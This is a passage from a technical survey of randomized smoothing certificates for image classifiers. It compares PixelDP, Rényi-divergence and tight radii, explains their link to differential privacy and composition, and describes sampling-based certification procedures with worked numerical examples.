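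At σ = 0.5, the vote measured on the Φ⁻¹ scale can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. A vote of 99% is 2.326 on this scale and a vote of 50% is 0, so an attacker has to move the input by at least 1.163 to lower the vote from 99% to 50%. Small increases add more to the radius when the vote is already close to 100%. Raising the vote from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.13.

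### The bound in between

Between PixelDP and the tight theorem came Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. They measured the difference between the two clouds by the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with one for each order λ above 1:

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^λ].

This is the logarithm of the average, over draws from Q, of the density ratio P/Q raised to the power λ. A higher order λ therefore gives more weight to places where the ratio is large.

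Their proof has three steps. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres lie a distance s apart, the divergence is λs²/(2σ²). Running the classifier on both clouds can only lower it, for much the same reason that post-processing can't weaken differential privacy. And for the top label to change, the divergence between the old and the new distribution of labels must reach a certain minimum, which is the cost of bringing the two leading labels level. Setting the first quantity below this minimum and solving for s gives

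r² = max over λ > 1 of −(2σ²/λ) · log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m),

where m = [(p_A^(1−λ) + p_B^(1−λ))/2]^(1/(1−λ)) is a kind of average of the two probabilities. (Cohen and colleagues restate this formula in an appendix, with a misprint in the last exponent.)

In the example, p_A + p_B = 1, so only 2m remains inside the logarithm. The best order is about λ = 1.4, which gives p_A^(−0.4) ≈ 1.004 and p_B^(−0.4) ≈ 6.310. Their average is 3.657, and raising it to the power −2.5 gives m ≈ 0.0391. The logarithm of 2m ≈ 0.0782 is −2.548, so r² ≈ (0.5/1.4) × 2.548 ≈ 0.910 and r ≈ 0.954.

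The three formulas compare as follows at σ = 0.5, with two labels:

| Top-label probability | PixelDP | Rényi divergence | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.118 | 0.337 | 0.421 |
| 99% | 0.277 | 0.954 | 1.163 |
| 99.9% | 0.284 | 1.288 | 1.545 |

Li and colleagues' bound recovers a little over 80% of the tight radius for confident predictions. PixelDP's recovers 28% in the top row and 18% in the bottom row, where its radius is close to its maximum. Both earlier proofs summarise the difference between the two noise distributions, as a pair (ε, δ) or a single divergence, and bound the vote from that summary. Cohen and colleagues bound the vote directly from the distributions, so they lose no information.

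### What "tight" leaves open

The radius is the best possible given only p_A and p_B, but for a particular network the true distance to the nearest adversarial example can be much larger. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme case with a single coordinate and σ = 1. The base classifier returns B within 0.61 of x and A everywhere else. At x, A still gets 54% of the vote, because most of the noisy samples fall outside that band. Any move away from x raises that share, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite, while the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1.

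The certificate is so small because it must hold even if all the votes for B come from one side, where an attacker could move towards them. In this example they lie evenly on both sides. Knowing where the votes for B lie should therefore allow a larger radius. The easiest such information to obtain seems to be the gradient of the smoothed score, which gives the rate at which the vote falls in the steepest direction.

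In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) calculated exactly how much knowing the gradient can increase the certified radius. For a given vote share, the gradient is steepest when the base classifier is a half-space. If the measured gradient is shallower, the base classifier can't be a half-space, and the worst case becomes a slab, with A between two parallel planes and B on both outer sides. When the gradient is zero, the slab is centred on x, so an attacker who moves towards one B region moves away from the other.

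The gradient helps only to a limited extent, because it can be zero without the wrong votes surrounding x in every direction. Two opposite regions are enough to balance it. The radius is then about what the original theorem would give with half as many wrong votes. In the running example, it rises from 1.163 to at most 1.288, an 11% gain. The gain is larger for uncertain predictions. At a vote of 60%, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.13 to 0.34, and in the narrow band example it raises it from 0.1 to 0.43, which is still far from infinite. Levine and colleagues also proved that their certificate is tight, so the vote and the gradient at x can't guarantee a larger radius.

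Estimating the gradient also takes many noisy copies of the input, and with plain sampling the number has to grow in proportion to the number of coordinates. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which reached the same certificate independently, estimates that this takes 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet one. It develops an estimator for which the number of samples grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of coordinates. Levine and colleagues tested their estimator on images of digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and even there the radii didn't grow noticeably until they used 10 million samples per image.

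They therefore proposed dipole smoothing, a variant that needs less computation. It runs the base classifier on pairs of opposite copies, x plus the noise and x minus the same noise. If both copies in a pair get the wrong label, the errors lie in opposite directions, so an attacker can't move x towards both at once. The computation needed to count such pairs doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a million samples per image, dipole smoothing modestly increased the certified radius, mostly where it was small. Where the radius was already large, the extra estimation error sometimes reduced it, typically by less than 1%.

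### Asking with a second kind of noise

The vote under a different noise distribution can also show where the errors lie. Suppose the base classifier is right 60% of the time under the full noise, but almost always right when the noise vector is short. The errors must then lie far from x, which rules out the worst-case half-space, because its boundary would pass close to x.

Li, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a certificate in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022). The usual form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma handles only one known vote, so they numerically minimise the vote at x + v over all base classifiers that match both observed votes. For two labels, they prove that one extra distribution can in principle reveal the true radius. But that distribution must cover exactly the region where the base classifier returns one of the labels, and knowing that region would make the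 certificate largely unnecessary.

Their more practical result assumes that the base classifier makes no errors within a ball around x that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. If the input has d coordinates and d is large enough, they can then certify a radius of at least 0.02σ√d. For an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.5, this comes to 3.9. Certifying that radius with the standard formula would require fewer than one wrong vote in a hundred trillion.

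This result requires smoothing with a modified Gaussian that puts much more weight on short noise. Li and colleagues show that without this change, no certification method can guarantee a radius that grows in proportion to √d. The result also requires the base classifier to be right with probability exactly 1 inside the ball, which no finite sample can establish. In their simulations, allowing for sampling error quickly suppressed the growth with d. With the usual 100,000 samples, the method still certified consistently larger radii than the standard one on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of the practical benefit is therefore a moderate improvement at fixed image size.

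If one extra distribution helps, more should help further. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) examines how far this can go by comparing each certificate with the "perfect" one, computed with full knowledge of the base classifier. Most of the analysis uses noise drawn evenly from a ball instead of Gaussian noise. Ettedgui and colleagues find that a certificate based on one noise distribution does not reflect how sharply the decision boundary bends. In their most extreme case, as the number of coordinates grows, the guaranteed vote after an attack falls towards 0 while the true vote stays close to 1.

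To see whether this happens with trained networks, they slightly enlarged the ball of noise for three CIFAR-10 models. If the single-noise certificate is the best possible for an image, the vote for the correct label must fall when the ball grows. The vote rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which suggests that better certificates exist for many ordinary images. However, the test counts any rise, however small, and doesn't measure how much larger the radius could be.

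Ettedgui and colleagues also prove that enough extra noise distributions can bring a certificate arbitrarily close to the perfect one. These distributions serve only to gather information, so the smoothed classifier and its accuracy stay the same. But in the general proof, the number of distributions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so the method can't be used on images unless something is already known about the shape of the decision boundary.

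### Assuming something about the network

The other way to get a larger radius is to restrict which base classifiers the theorem covers. The worst-case classifier, a half-space, jumps from full confidence in A to none at its boundary, which a network whose scores change gradually can't do. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger radius for a base classifier whose score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The score can then fall from 1 to 0 only over a distance of at least 1/L, so the worst case has a ramp in place of the sharp boundary. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, values close to those of one network trained in the paper, the radius is about 18% larger when the smoothed score is near one half. The gain shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident or the noise increases.

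L is hard to determine. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid upper bound, but for a standard 110-layer network trained with noise of σ = 0.5, it is about 10 billion. Delattre and colleagues searched near actual images for the steepest place they could find, and got an estimate of 19. For a network designed to change slowly, the bound was 6 and the estimate was 4.8. A search can miss a steeper place, so the larger certified accuracies they report from such estimates are approximations, not guarantees.

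## Is the tight radius still a result about differential privacy?

Cohen and colleagues' proof uses neither ε nor δ, and it gave a radius about four times PixelDP's in the running example, so there was little reason to keep deriving certificates from privacy. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) call this an "abandonment" and try to reverse it. (Their last author, Mathias Lécuyer, was first author of the PixelDP paper.) They show that the tight radius does follow from differential privacy if the privacy guarantee is expressed as a limit on statistical tests and not as a single pair (ε, δ).

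### Privacy as a limit on guessing

When the hospital publishes a noisy count of its patients with some illness, an observer who knows every other record may want to decide whether Anna is among them. A false alarm is saying that she is there when she isn't, and a miss is saying that she isn't when she is. An observer who ignores the figure and says "yes" at random with probability t has a false-alarm rate of t and a miss rate of 1 − t. A useful figure lets the observer do better. The trade-off function gives, for each false-alarm rate t, the lowest miss rate that any test can reach.

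*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines privacy by this curve. A randomised procedure is f-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs, no test with false-alarm rate t has a miss rate below f(t). A higher curve means more privacy, and the line 1 − t means that the output reveals nothing about which of the two inputs was used.

The older definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, is a special case of this one. If S is the set of outputs that make the observer say "yes", the older definition limits the detection rate to e^ε · t + δ, where t is the false alarm rate. Wasserman and Zhou described privacy in terms of tests in 2010, eight years before PixelDP.

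For Gaussian noise, the trade-off function is easy to work out. Two neighbouring inputs lie a distance r apart, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Only the position along the line between them helps the observer, so the task is to tell a standard normal distribution from one shifted by μ = r/σ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test says "shifted" whenever the observation exceeds some cut-off. A false-alarm rate of t puts the cut-off at Φ⁻¹(1 − t), and the test then misses a real shift with probability

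G_μ(t) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − t) − μ).

Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 there is basically no privacy, because an observer can keep both error rates down to 7%.

### The radius from the trade-off curve

To apply differential privacy to the attack, let x be the original image and x + v the altered one, and treat any two images within distance r as neighbours. The noisy image is G_μ-differentially private with μ = r/σ, and so is the label the base classifier returns for it, because post-processing preserves this guarantee.

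Lyu and colleagues use the classifier itself as the test. Suppose first that an observer says "altered" whenever the base classifier returns the runner-up label B. At x this happens with probability at most p_B, which is the false-alarm rate. At x + v it can happen with probability at most 1 − f(p_B), because otherwise this test would beat the trade-off curve. Now suppose that the observer says "altered" whenever the label is anything except A. The false-alarm rate is at most 1 − p_A. A miss means that the classifier still returns A at x + v, so A's new vote is at least f(1 − p_A). The label is therefore safe if

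f(1 − p_A) > 1 − f(p_B).

This holds for any f and any notion of neighbour. Substituting G_μ makes the left side Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the right side Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These are the lower and upper bounds in Cohen and colleagues' proof, and solving for r gives exactly their radius.

In the running example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01), the radius of 1.163 corresponds to μ = 2.326, and the curve at t = 0.01 is exactly one half. An observer who tolerates 1% false alarms would therefore miss half of all attacks of that size, and one who makes the two error rates equal could keep both to about 12%. This is poor privacy, but it is enough for the certificate, which only requires that an attack can't raise B's share of the vote from 1% to a majority.

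### One pair, or all of them

A single pair (ε, δ) describes a trade-off curve only roughly. It gives two sloping straight lines, mirror images of each other, that the true curve can't cross. Each value of ε has its own smallest δ, and the privacy profile δ(ε) is the list of all of them. For Gaussian noise it is

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Balle and Wang (2018) proved in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if δ is at least this large.

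The profile and the curve contain the same information. To get from the curve to the profile, take the largest value of 1 − f(t) − e^ε · t over all t. To get back, draw the two lines for every ε ≥ 0 and keep the highest at each t:

f(t) = max over ε ≥ 0 of the larger of 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε · t and e^(−ε) · (1 − δ(ε) − t).

Dong and colleagues proved this equivalence for the usual case in which neighbours are interchangeable. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends it to one-way relations, such as a training set and a copy with records removed. The same paper then states the robustness condition directly in terms of the profile. For one kind of change, the label is safe if

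max over ε of e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lower bound on A's vote, and the second is one minus the upper bound on B's. Each maximum runs over all real numbers, including negative ones. When neighbours are interchangeable, using a negative ε amounts to applying the ordinary inequality to the opposite event, "not A" instead of "A".

The running example shows how this recovers the tight radius. At r = 1.163, the best choice is ε = μ²/2 ≈ 2.71. The profile there is Φ(0) − e^2.71 · Φ(−2.326), or 0.5 − 14.97 × 0.01 ≈ 0.35. A runner-up with 1% of the vote at x can therefore have at most

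14.97 × 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.50

of the vote at x + v. The sum is exactly one half before rounding, because the line for this ε touches the curve at t = 0.01. Other values of ε give true but weaker limits on the runner-up: 0.64 for ε = 1 and 0.73 for ε = 4.

### Where PixelDP lost three quarters of the radius

PixelDP certified a radius of 0.277 in this example, with ε = 1 and δ ≈ 0.246. Much of the shortfall came from its noise formula, σ = r√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. If we keep PixelDP's robustness condition and the same ε and δ, but replace the formula with Balle and Wang's exact condition, the radius rises to about 0.66.

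Balle and Wang identify two steps in the classical proof that make its bound loose. The proof requires the logarithm of the density ratio to exceed ε with probability at most δ. This counts the whole probability of those outcomes towards δ, whereas the definition counts only the part in excess of e^ε times their probability under the other input. The proof then replaces the exact Gaussian tail with a simpler upper bound. The result also covers only ε below 1, and Balle and Wang show that it cannot be extended to all ε. For large ε and any δ of practical interest, the noise has to be at least r/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly than the formula's 1/ε. PixelDP therefore could not use the pair that recovers the tight radius, which has ε ≈ 2.71.

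The rest of the gap, from 0.66 to 1.163, comes from using one (ε, δ) pair for both labels and always applying it in the same way. At ε ≈ 2.71 and δ ≈ 0.35, PixelDP's lower bound on A's probability at x + v is (0.99 − 0.35)/14.97, or about 4%. Applying the same inequality to "not A" gives a much better bound. Since "not A" has probability 0.01 at x, the inequality limits its probability at x + v to at most one half, so A's probability there is at least one half.

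With more than two labels, the best (ε, δ) pair for the top label usually differs from the best pair for the runner-up. If the top label A has 60% of the vote and the runner-up has 10%, the tight radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38. At that distance, the best lower bound on A's share comes from ε ≈ 0.10 and δ ≈ 0.26, and the best upper bound on the runner-up's share comes from ε ≈ 0.69 and δ ≈ 0.10. Both bounds are 30%. PixelDP uses a single pair for both labels, so it can't get the best bound on both here.

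### Rényi divergences and f-divergences

Other researchers linked smoothing and privacy through different measures of closeness. In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) call a randomised classifier robust if its output distributions at x and at every nearby point have a small Rényi divergence. Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the original definition, puts the same limit on the output distributions for neighbouring databases. It follows directly from the definitions that the two conditions are equivalent once "neighbour" means "nearby image". The note gives no certified radius. Deriving one also requires showing when close distributions must have the same top label, which Li, Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2018.

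That step reached 0.954 in the running example, against 1.163 for the tight bound. A theorem that David Blackwell published around 1950 helps explain why the trade-off curve can do better. The theorem is that if one pair of distributions is at least as easy to tell apart as another at every false-alarm rate, some randomised procedure turns the first pair into the second. The trade-off curve therefore determines every divergence that post-processing can't increase, including the Rényi divergences. Dong and colleagues show that Rényi differential privacy is less informative than the curve, and they attribute this kind of loss to summarising too early.

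In a 2020 paper, Dvijotham and colleagues built certificates from f-divergences, which are easy to confuse with f-differential privacy because of the name. An f-divergence is a single number, obtained by applying a convex function f to the ratio of two densities and averaging the result, whereas the f in f-differential privacy is a trade-off function, which is an entire curve. Dvijotham and colleagues wanted to cover more kinds of noise and more ways of measuring the attacker's change. One of their results resembles the step from profile to curve, since the quantity behind the profile is an f-divergence, but they did not connect their work to privacy.

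### Looking twice

So far, the privacy view has produced only a radius that Cohen and colleagues already had. Lyu and colleagues wanted the privacy view for composition, the part of privacy theory that deals with repeated releases from the same data.

Suppose a classifier processes an image twice, with fresh noise each time, and the second step can depend on the result of the first. The two steps have privacy levels μ₁ and μ₂. If the second step did not depend on the first, the two noisy images could be treated as one larger noisy image, and by Pythagoras the shift between x and x + v would be √(μ₁² + μ₂²) standard deviations long. Dong and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the second step does depend on the first, as long as the second has privacy level μ₂ for every possible result of the first.

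Setting μᵢ = r/σᵢ for k looks gives the theorem behind Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS). If p_A and p_B now describe the votes of the whole multi-step procedure, the certified radius is

r = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)).

Two looks at σ = 0.707 each therefore count as one look at σ = 0.5, and a vote of 99% to 1% again certifies 1.163. Averaging two ordinary noisy copies would also reduce the noise from 0.707 to 0.5, so letting the first look influence the second does not reduce the radius. The older rule, which adds the ε values and the δ values, certifies only about 0.93, even with the best (ε, δ) pair that can be used for both looks.

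This composition happens inside a single run. As with PixelDP, the many runs that estimate the vote don't have to be private as a group.

### Using the first look to choose where to look

The design Lyu and colleagues tested is for attackers who may change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount (an ℓ∞ bound). Ordinary Gaussian smoothing gives very small guarantees against such attackers when images are large. A change of size s in every one of d coordinates has ℓ2 length s√d, so the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

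In the first look, ARS adds noise of level σ₁ to the whole image. A small U-Net, a network that produces one output per pixel, takes the noisy image as input and outputs a mask of weights between 0 and 1. The second look multiplies the original image by the mask and adds noise again. Pixels with low weights contribute less to the attacker's total perturbation, so the second look needs less noise for the same privacy level. Its noise shrinks in proportion to ‖w‖₂/√d, where w is the list of weights. The base classifier then receives a weighted average of the two looks.

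If the mask keeps a quarter of the coordinates, the attacker's largest possible ℓ2 change after masking is halved, so the second look can use half the noise. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.707, the second look's noise is 0.354. Combining the two looks in the best proportion leaves noise of about 0.32 on the pixels the mask keeps, compared with 0.5 for ordinary smoothing with the same budget. The guarantee also covers attempts to fool the mask, because the mask depends on the image only through the noisy first look.

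The saving disappears for ℓ2 attacks because the attacker can use the whole budget on pixels that the mask keeps. The second look then needs as much noise as before.

How much the design gains depends on how much of the picture is irrelevant. For one benchmark, Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 pictures onto larger background photographs, at random positions along the edge. For another, they cropped photographs of faces from the CelebA collection at random and asked whether the mouth was slightly open. ImageNet they left as it was. At σ = 0.5, the averages over three training runs were:

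| Task | Measure | Ordinary smoothing | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no background | Accuracy | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 on a 96 × 96 background | Accuracy | 56.6% | 69.8% |
| CelebA, mouth open or not | Accuracy | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| CelebA, mouth open or not | Certified at 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 57.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet | Certified at 0.001 | 48.9% | 50.5% |

The largest gains are on the tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to reward masking. Without a background, a fixed mask learned during training did slightly better than ARS on CIFAR-10 (64.8%), though the CIFAR-10 rows use only 200 test images. On CelebA a fixed mask hardly helped, because the mouth could be almost anywhere in the picture. ImageNet is the fairest test of the method because its irrelevant pixels were not arranged for the experiment, and the certified gain there was at most 1.6 points.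 At σ = 0.25, ARS trained from start to finish was slightly less accurate than ordinary smoothing (65.7% against 66.5%).

The ImageNet result may understate the benefit. The certification procedure accepts a label only if it wins more than half of the vote. Without this requirement, ARS raised the share of correct predictions at σ = 1 from 47.9% to 53.8%, but many of the extra correct labels won with less than half of the vote. Using the runner-up's vote as well could certify some of these.

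The certified changes are tiny. Brightness values in an image file come in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the CelebA certificate covers one step per coordinate and the ImageNet certificate about a quarter of a step. ARS also needs a larger model and roughly twice the computation. Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture took 26 seconds instead of 12 on the same processor.

### Is this only a change of vocabulary?

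Lyu and colleagues say that their derivation of the tight radius only reproves a known result. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* states that the trade-off view "mainly provides a reformulation of the original optimization problem". Finding the trade-off function of a new kind of noise still requires searching for the best test, usually with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and a direct certificate requires the same work.

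The objection is right for a single look at the image. Cohen and colleagues had already solved that case completely, and renaming their worst classifier "the best test" doesn't increase the radius. Even the theorem for several looks doesn't strictly depend on privacy theory. Dong and colleagues' proof of composition uses only the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so someone working on robustness could have proved the theorem from scratch.

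But nobody working on smoothing had done so. Lyu and colleagues report that earlier attempts to adapt smoothing to each test image were either unsound or adapted very little. Privacy researchers had needed a composition theorem from the start because their algorithms query the same data repeatedly, and with that theorem the proof for ARS takes two lines. The link to differential privacy is useful because it gives smoothing researchers results that have already been proved.

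The simple rule for adding up looks works because, for Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the density ratio is normally distributed, and sums of independent normal variables are normal. When different random steps are combined, the trade-off function exists but usually has no formula, so the distribution of the sum of log ratios has to be computed numerically. Privacy researchers have written software that does this and produces privacy profiles, which can be converted into trade-off curves because the two are equivalent. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses Google's differential privacy library to combine the noise of private training with noise on the test image, and obtains certificates against attackers who tamper with both the training data and the test image.

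## How is a radius computed when the probabilities can only be sampled?

The radius formulas so far assume that the top-label probability p_A is known. Computing it exactly would require integrating the noise density around x over the region where the base classifier returns A. No formula describes that region for a large network, and an ImageNet image has too many coordinates for a point-by-point search. Smoothing methods therefore estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies of x.

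Cohen and colleagues built two procedures that use such samples. PREDICT returns a label, and CERTIFY returns a label and a radius. Either can abstain, and each is wrong with probability at most α, which the user sets.

### PREDICT

1. Add fresh noise to n copies of x, run the base classifier on each, and count the votes for every label.
2. Take the two labels with the most votes.
3. Ask how often a fair coin, tossed once for each of their combined votes, would give a split at least this uneven. If the answer is α or less, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

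With α = 0.001 and 100 votes shared between two labels, PREDICT returns the leading label if it has at least 67 votes and otherwise abstains. With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either abstains or returns the label the smoothed classifier actually assigns.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The share of correct answers rose only from 65% to 69%, because the smoothed classifier was wrong on most of the images where PREDICT had abstained.

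An attacker can exploit abstention, because the certificate guarantees only that A stays the most frequent label, even if by a small margin. In the running example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99), an attack of size 1.1 is within the certified radius of 1.163 but can reduce A's share of the vote to 55%. PREDICT with 100 copies would then abstain about 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out that one could also certify a margin. Guaranteeing A at least 80% of the vote, enough for PREDICT to almost always return A with 100 copies, would reduce the radius to 0.74.

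### CERTIFY

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as a guess at A.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger sample, usually 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the guessed label only.
3. Turn this count into a lower bound on p_A that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

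The second sample has to be fresh because the winning label's share of the votes that selected it tends to overestimate its true probability. Suppose two labels each have a true probability of exactly one half. If CERTIFY used the same votes to pick the winner and estimate its probability, either label could wrongly appear to be above one half, and the failure probability would double.

A wrong guess in step 1 does not weaken the guarantee. If A's true share is 60% and another label's is 40%, the wrong label leads among 100 copies about 2% of the time. That label then gets about 40% of the large sample, so CERTIFY abstains.

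For step 3, CERTIFY uses the 1934 Clopper–Pearson bound. Given k votes out of n, the lower bound on p_A is the value of p at which the chance of k or more votes is exactly α. If the true p_A were lower than this, the chance of k or more votes would be less than α.

Suppose the classifier assigns 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies to class A, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The lower bound on p_A is 0.98899, its Φ⁻¹ is 2.290, and the radius is 1.145. If p_A were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling reduces the radius by less than 2% here.

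CERTIFY treats all the remaining votes as belonging to one runner-up, which is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues found that this was usually close to the truth. The alternative is to bound p_B separately and split α between the two bounds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reports that this raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 from 0.50 to 0.61. The true runner-up need not be known, because the label with the second-highest count has at least as many votes, so its upper bound is at least as high. Delattre and colleagues partition the classes into groups to tighten the bounds.

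### Why a unanimous vote still gives a limited radius

If all n copies vote for A, the true p_A may still be slightly below 1. A label with probability p wins every vote with probability pⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is the p for which pⁿ = α. The largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the sample size has the following effect:

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% vote for A | Radius if all vote for A |
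|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.16 | 2.17 |

When 99% of the noisy copies vote for the same class, 1,000 copies give 86% of the radius that 100,000 give. Larger samples matter mainly when the vote is nearly unanimous, and even then the radius grows slowly with sample size. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

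In almost every published graph of certified accuracy, the curve falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops straight to zero at this cap. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images at a radius of 1.5 and none at 2.0, because the cap is 1.91. Some of those images may well be robust at 2.0, but 100,000 votes are too few to certify them at that radius.

Voráček reduces the drop a little. The Clopper–Pearson bound is looser than necessary because a count can take only n + 1 values, so for most values of p the bound fails less often than the allowed probability α. Voráček's version draws a random number w between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring counts. It fails with probability exactly α, and no valid bound does better. After a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n). At w = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, this raises the cap on the radius by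 less than 1%. When w falls below α, a unanimous vote gives a bound of 1 and so an unlimited radius. These cases account for much of the failure probability that Clopper–Pearson leaves unused.

### One certificate or ten thousand

The usual α of 0.001 applies to each input separately. If the noise is truly random and the arithmetic is sound, CERTIFY has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a false radius for a given image. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. If the chance were close to this limit for every image, at least one false certificate would be almost certain.

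Whether a few false certificates matter depends on the claim. They hardly change certified accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for them. If the certified accuracy from CERTIFY is 43% on 10,000 images, the true figure is at least 42.8%, with 99.9% confidence. For 49% on 500 images, the corrected figure is 48.0%. Their published results omit the correction because it was so small.

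Other claims need every certificate to be true at once. In *segmentation*, which labels each pixel, a statement about the whole picture may rest on thousands of separate tests. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) therefore controls the family-wise error rate, the chance that any of the N tests gives a false result. The Bonferroni method runs each test at α/N. The Holm method gives the same guarantee with fewer abstentions. It sorts the tests from the strongest evidence to the weakest and compares their p-values with α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on up to α, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses the same corrections for models with many outputs.

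The stricter standard reduces the radius only slightly. Covering 10,000 certificates together requires α = 0.0000001 for each one. In the running example, this lowers the radius from 1.145 to 1.133, and the cap from 1.91 to 1.80.

### The bill

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture with a 110-layer network on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. An ImageNet picture took 110 seconds with a 50-layer network, so they certified only 500 of them. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the full set of 50,000 would have taken more than 1,500 hours. PREDICT took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100 noisy copies.

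### Stopping when the answer is clear

Most of those 100,000 copies are unnecessary if we only need to know whether an image is robust at one chosen radius. At σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A to exceed Φ(0.5), or 69%, so there is little point in drawing more copies if the first few dozen votes are unanimous.

CERTIFY can't check its bound after every vote and stop as soon as the result is favourable, because each check adds a chance of error and the total can exceed α. Horváth and colleagues dealt with this in 2022 by fixing four sample sizes in advance, from 100 to 120,000, and allowing each check a failure probability of α/4.

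Voráček replaces the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with probability at least 1 − α, however long sampling continues. One construction checks only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and gives the k-th check a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities sum to α over infinitely many checks.

The other construction imagines a gambler who bets on each vote. Each candidate value p is tested with bets that pay fair odds if p is the true probability of a vote for A. After t votes, of which H went to A, the gambler stakes a fraction q = (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on A and the rest against. A vote for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by q/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is the true value, the wealth stays the same on average, and the chance that it *ever* grows a thousandfold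 is at most one in a thousand. The procedure can therefore rule out p at α = 0.001 once the wealth has grown that much.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the average number of copies needed to settle one radius was:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Checks at growing intervals | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

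The figures depend on the network. With a retrained network, the betting method needed 2,206 copies at radius 0.5 instead of 531, which was still fewer than the older method's 4,150.

The guarantee still holds in full, with the same α for each input. However, the user doesn't learn the largest certifiable radius, because sampling stops once it is clear whether the chosen radius can be certified. An image whose p_A is very close to the threshold can also need an enormous number of copies. There is no saving over the usual 100,000 copies when the goal is an accurate estimate of p_A, since narrowing the range to 0.01 took about 200,000 on average.

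### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid running the network on any noisy copies. Their method runs it once on the clean image and computes how its internal features respond to small changes. Treating that response as linear gives an approximate normal distribution for the label scores under noise. The method converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes little computation, and counts how often A comes out highest. Finally, it applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count and puts the result into the usual radius formula.

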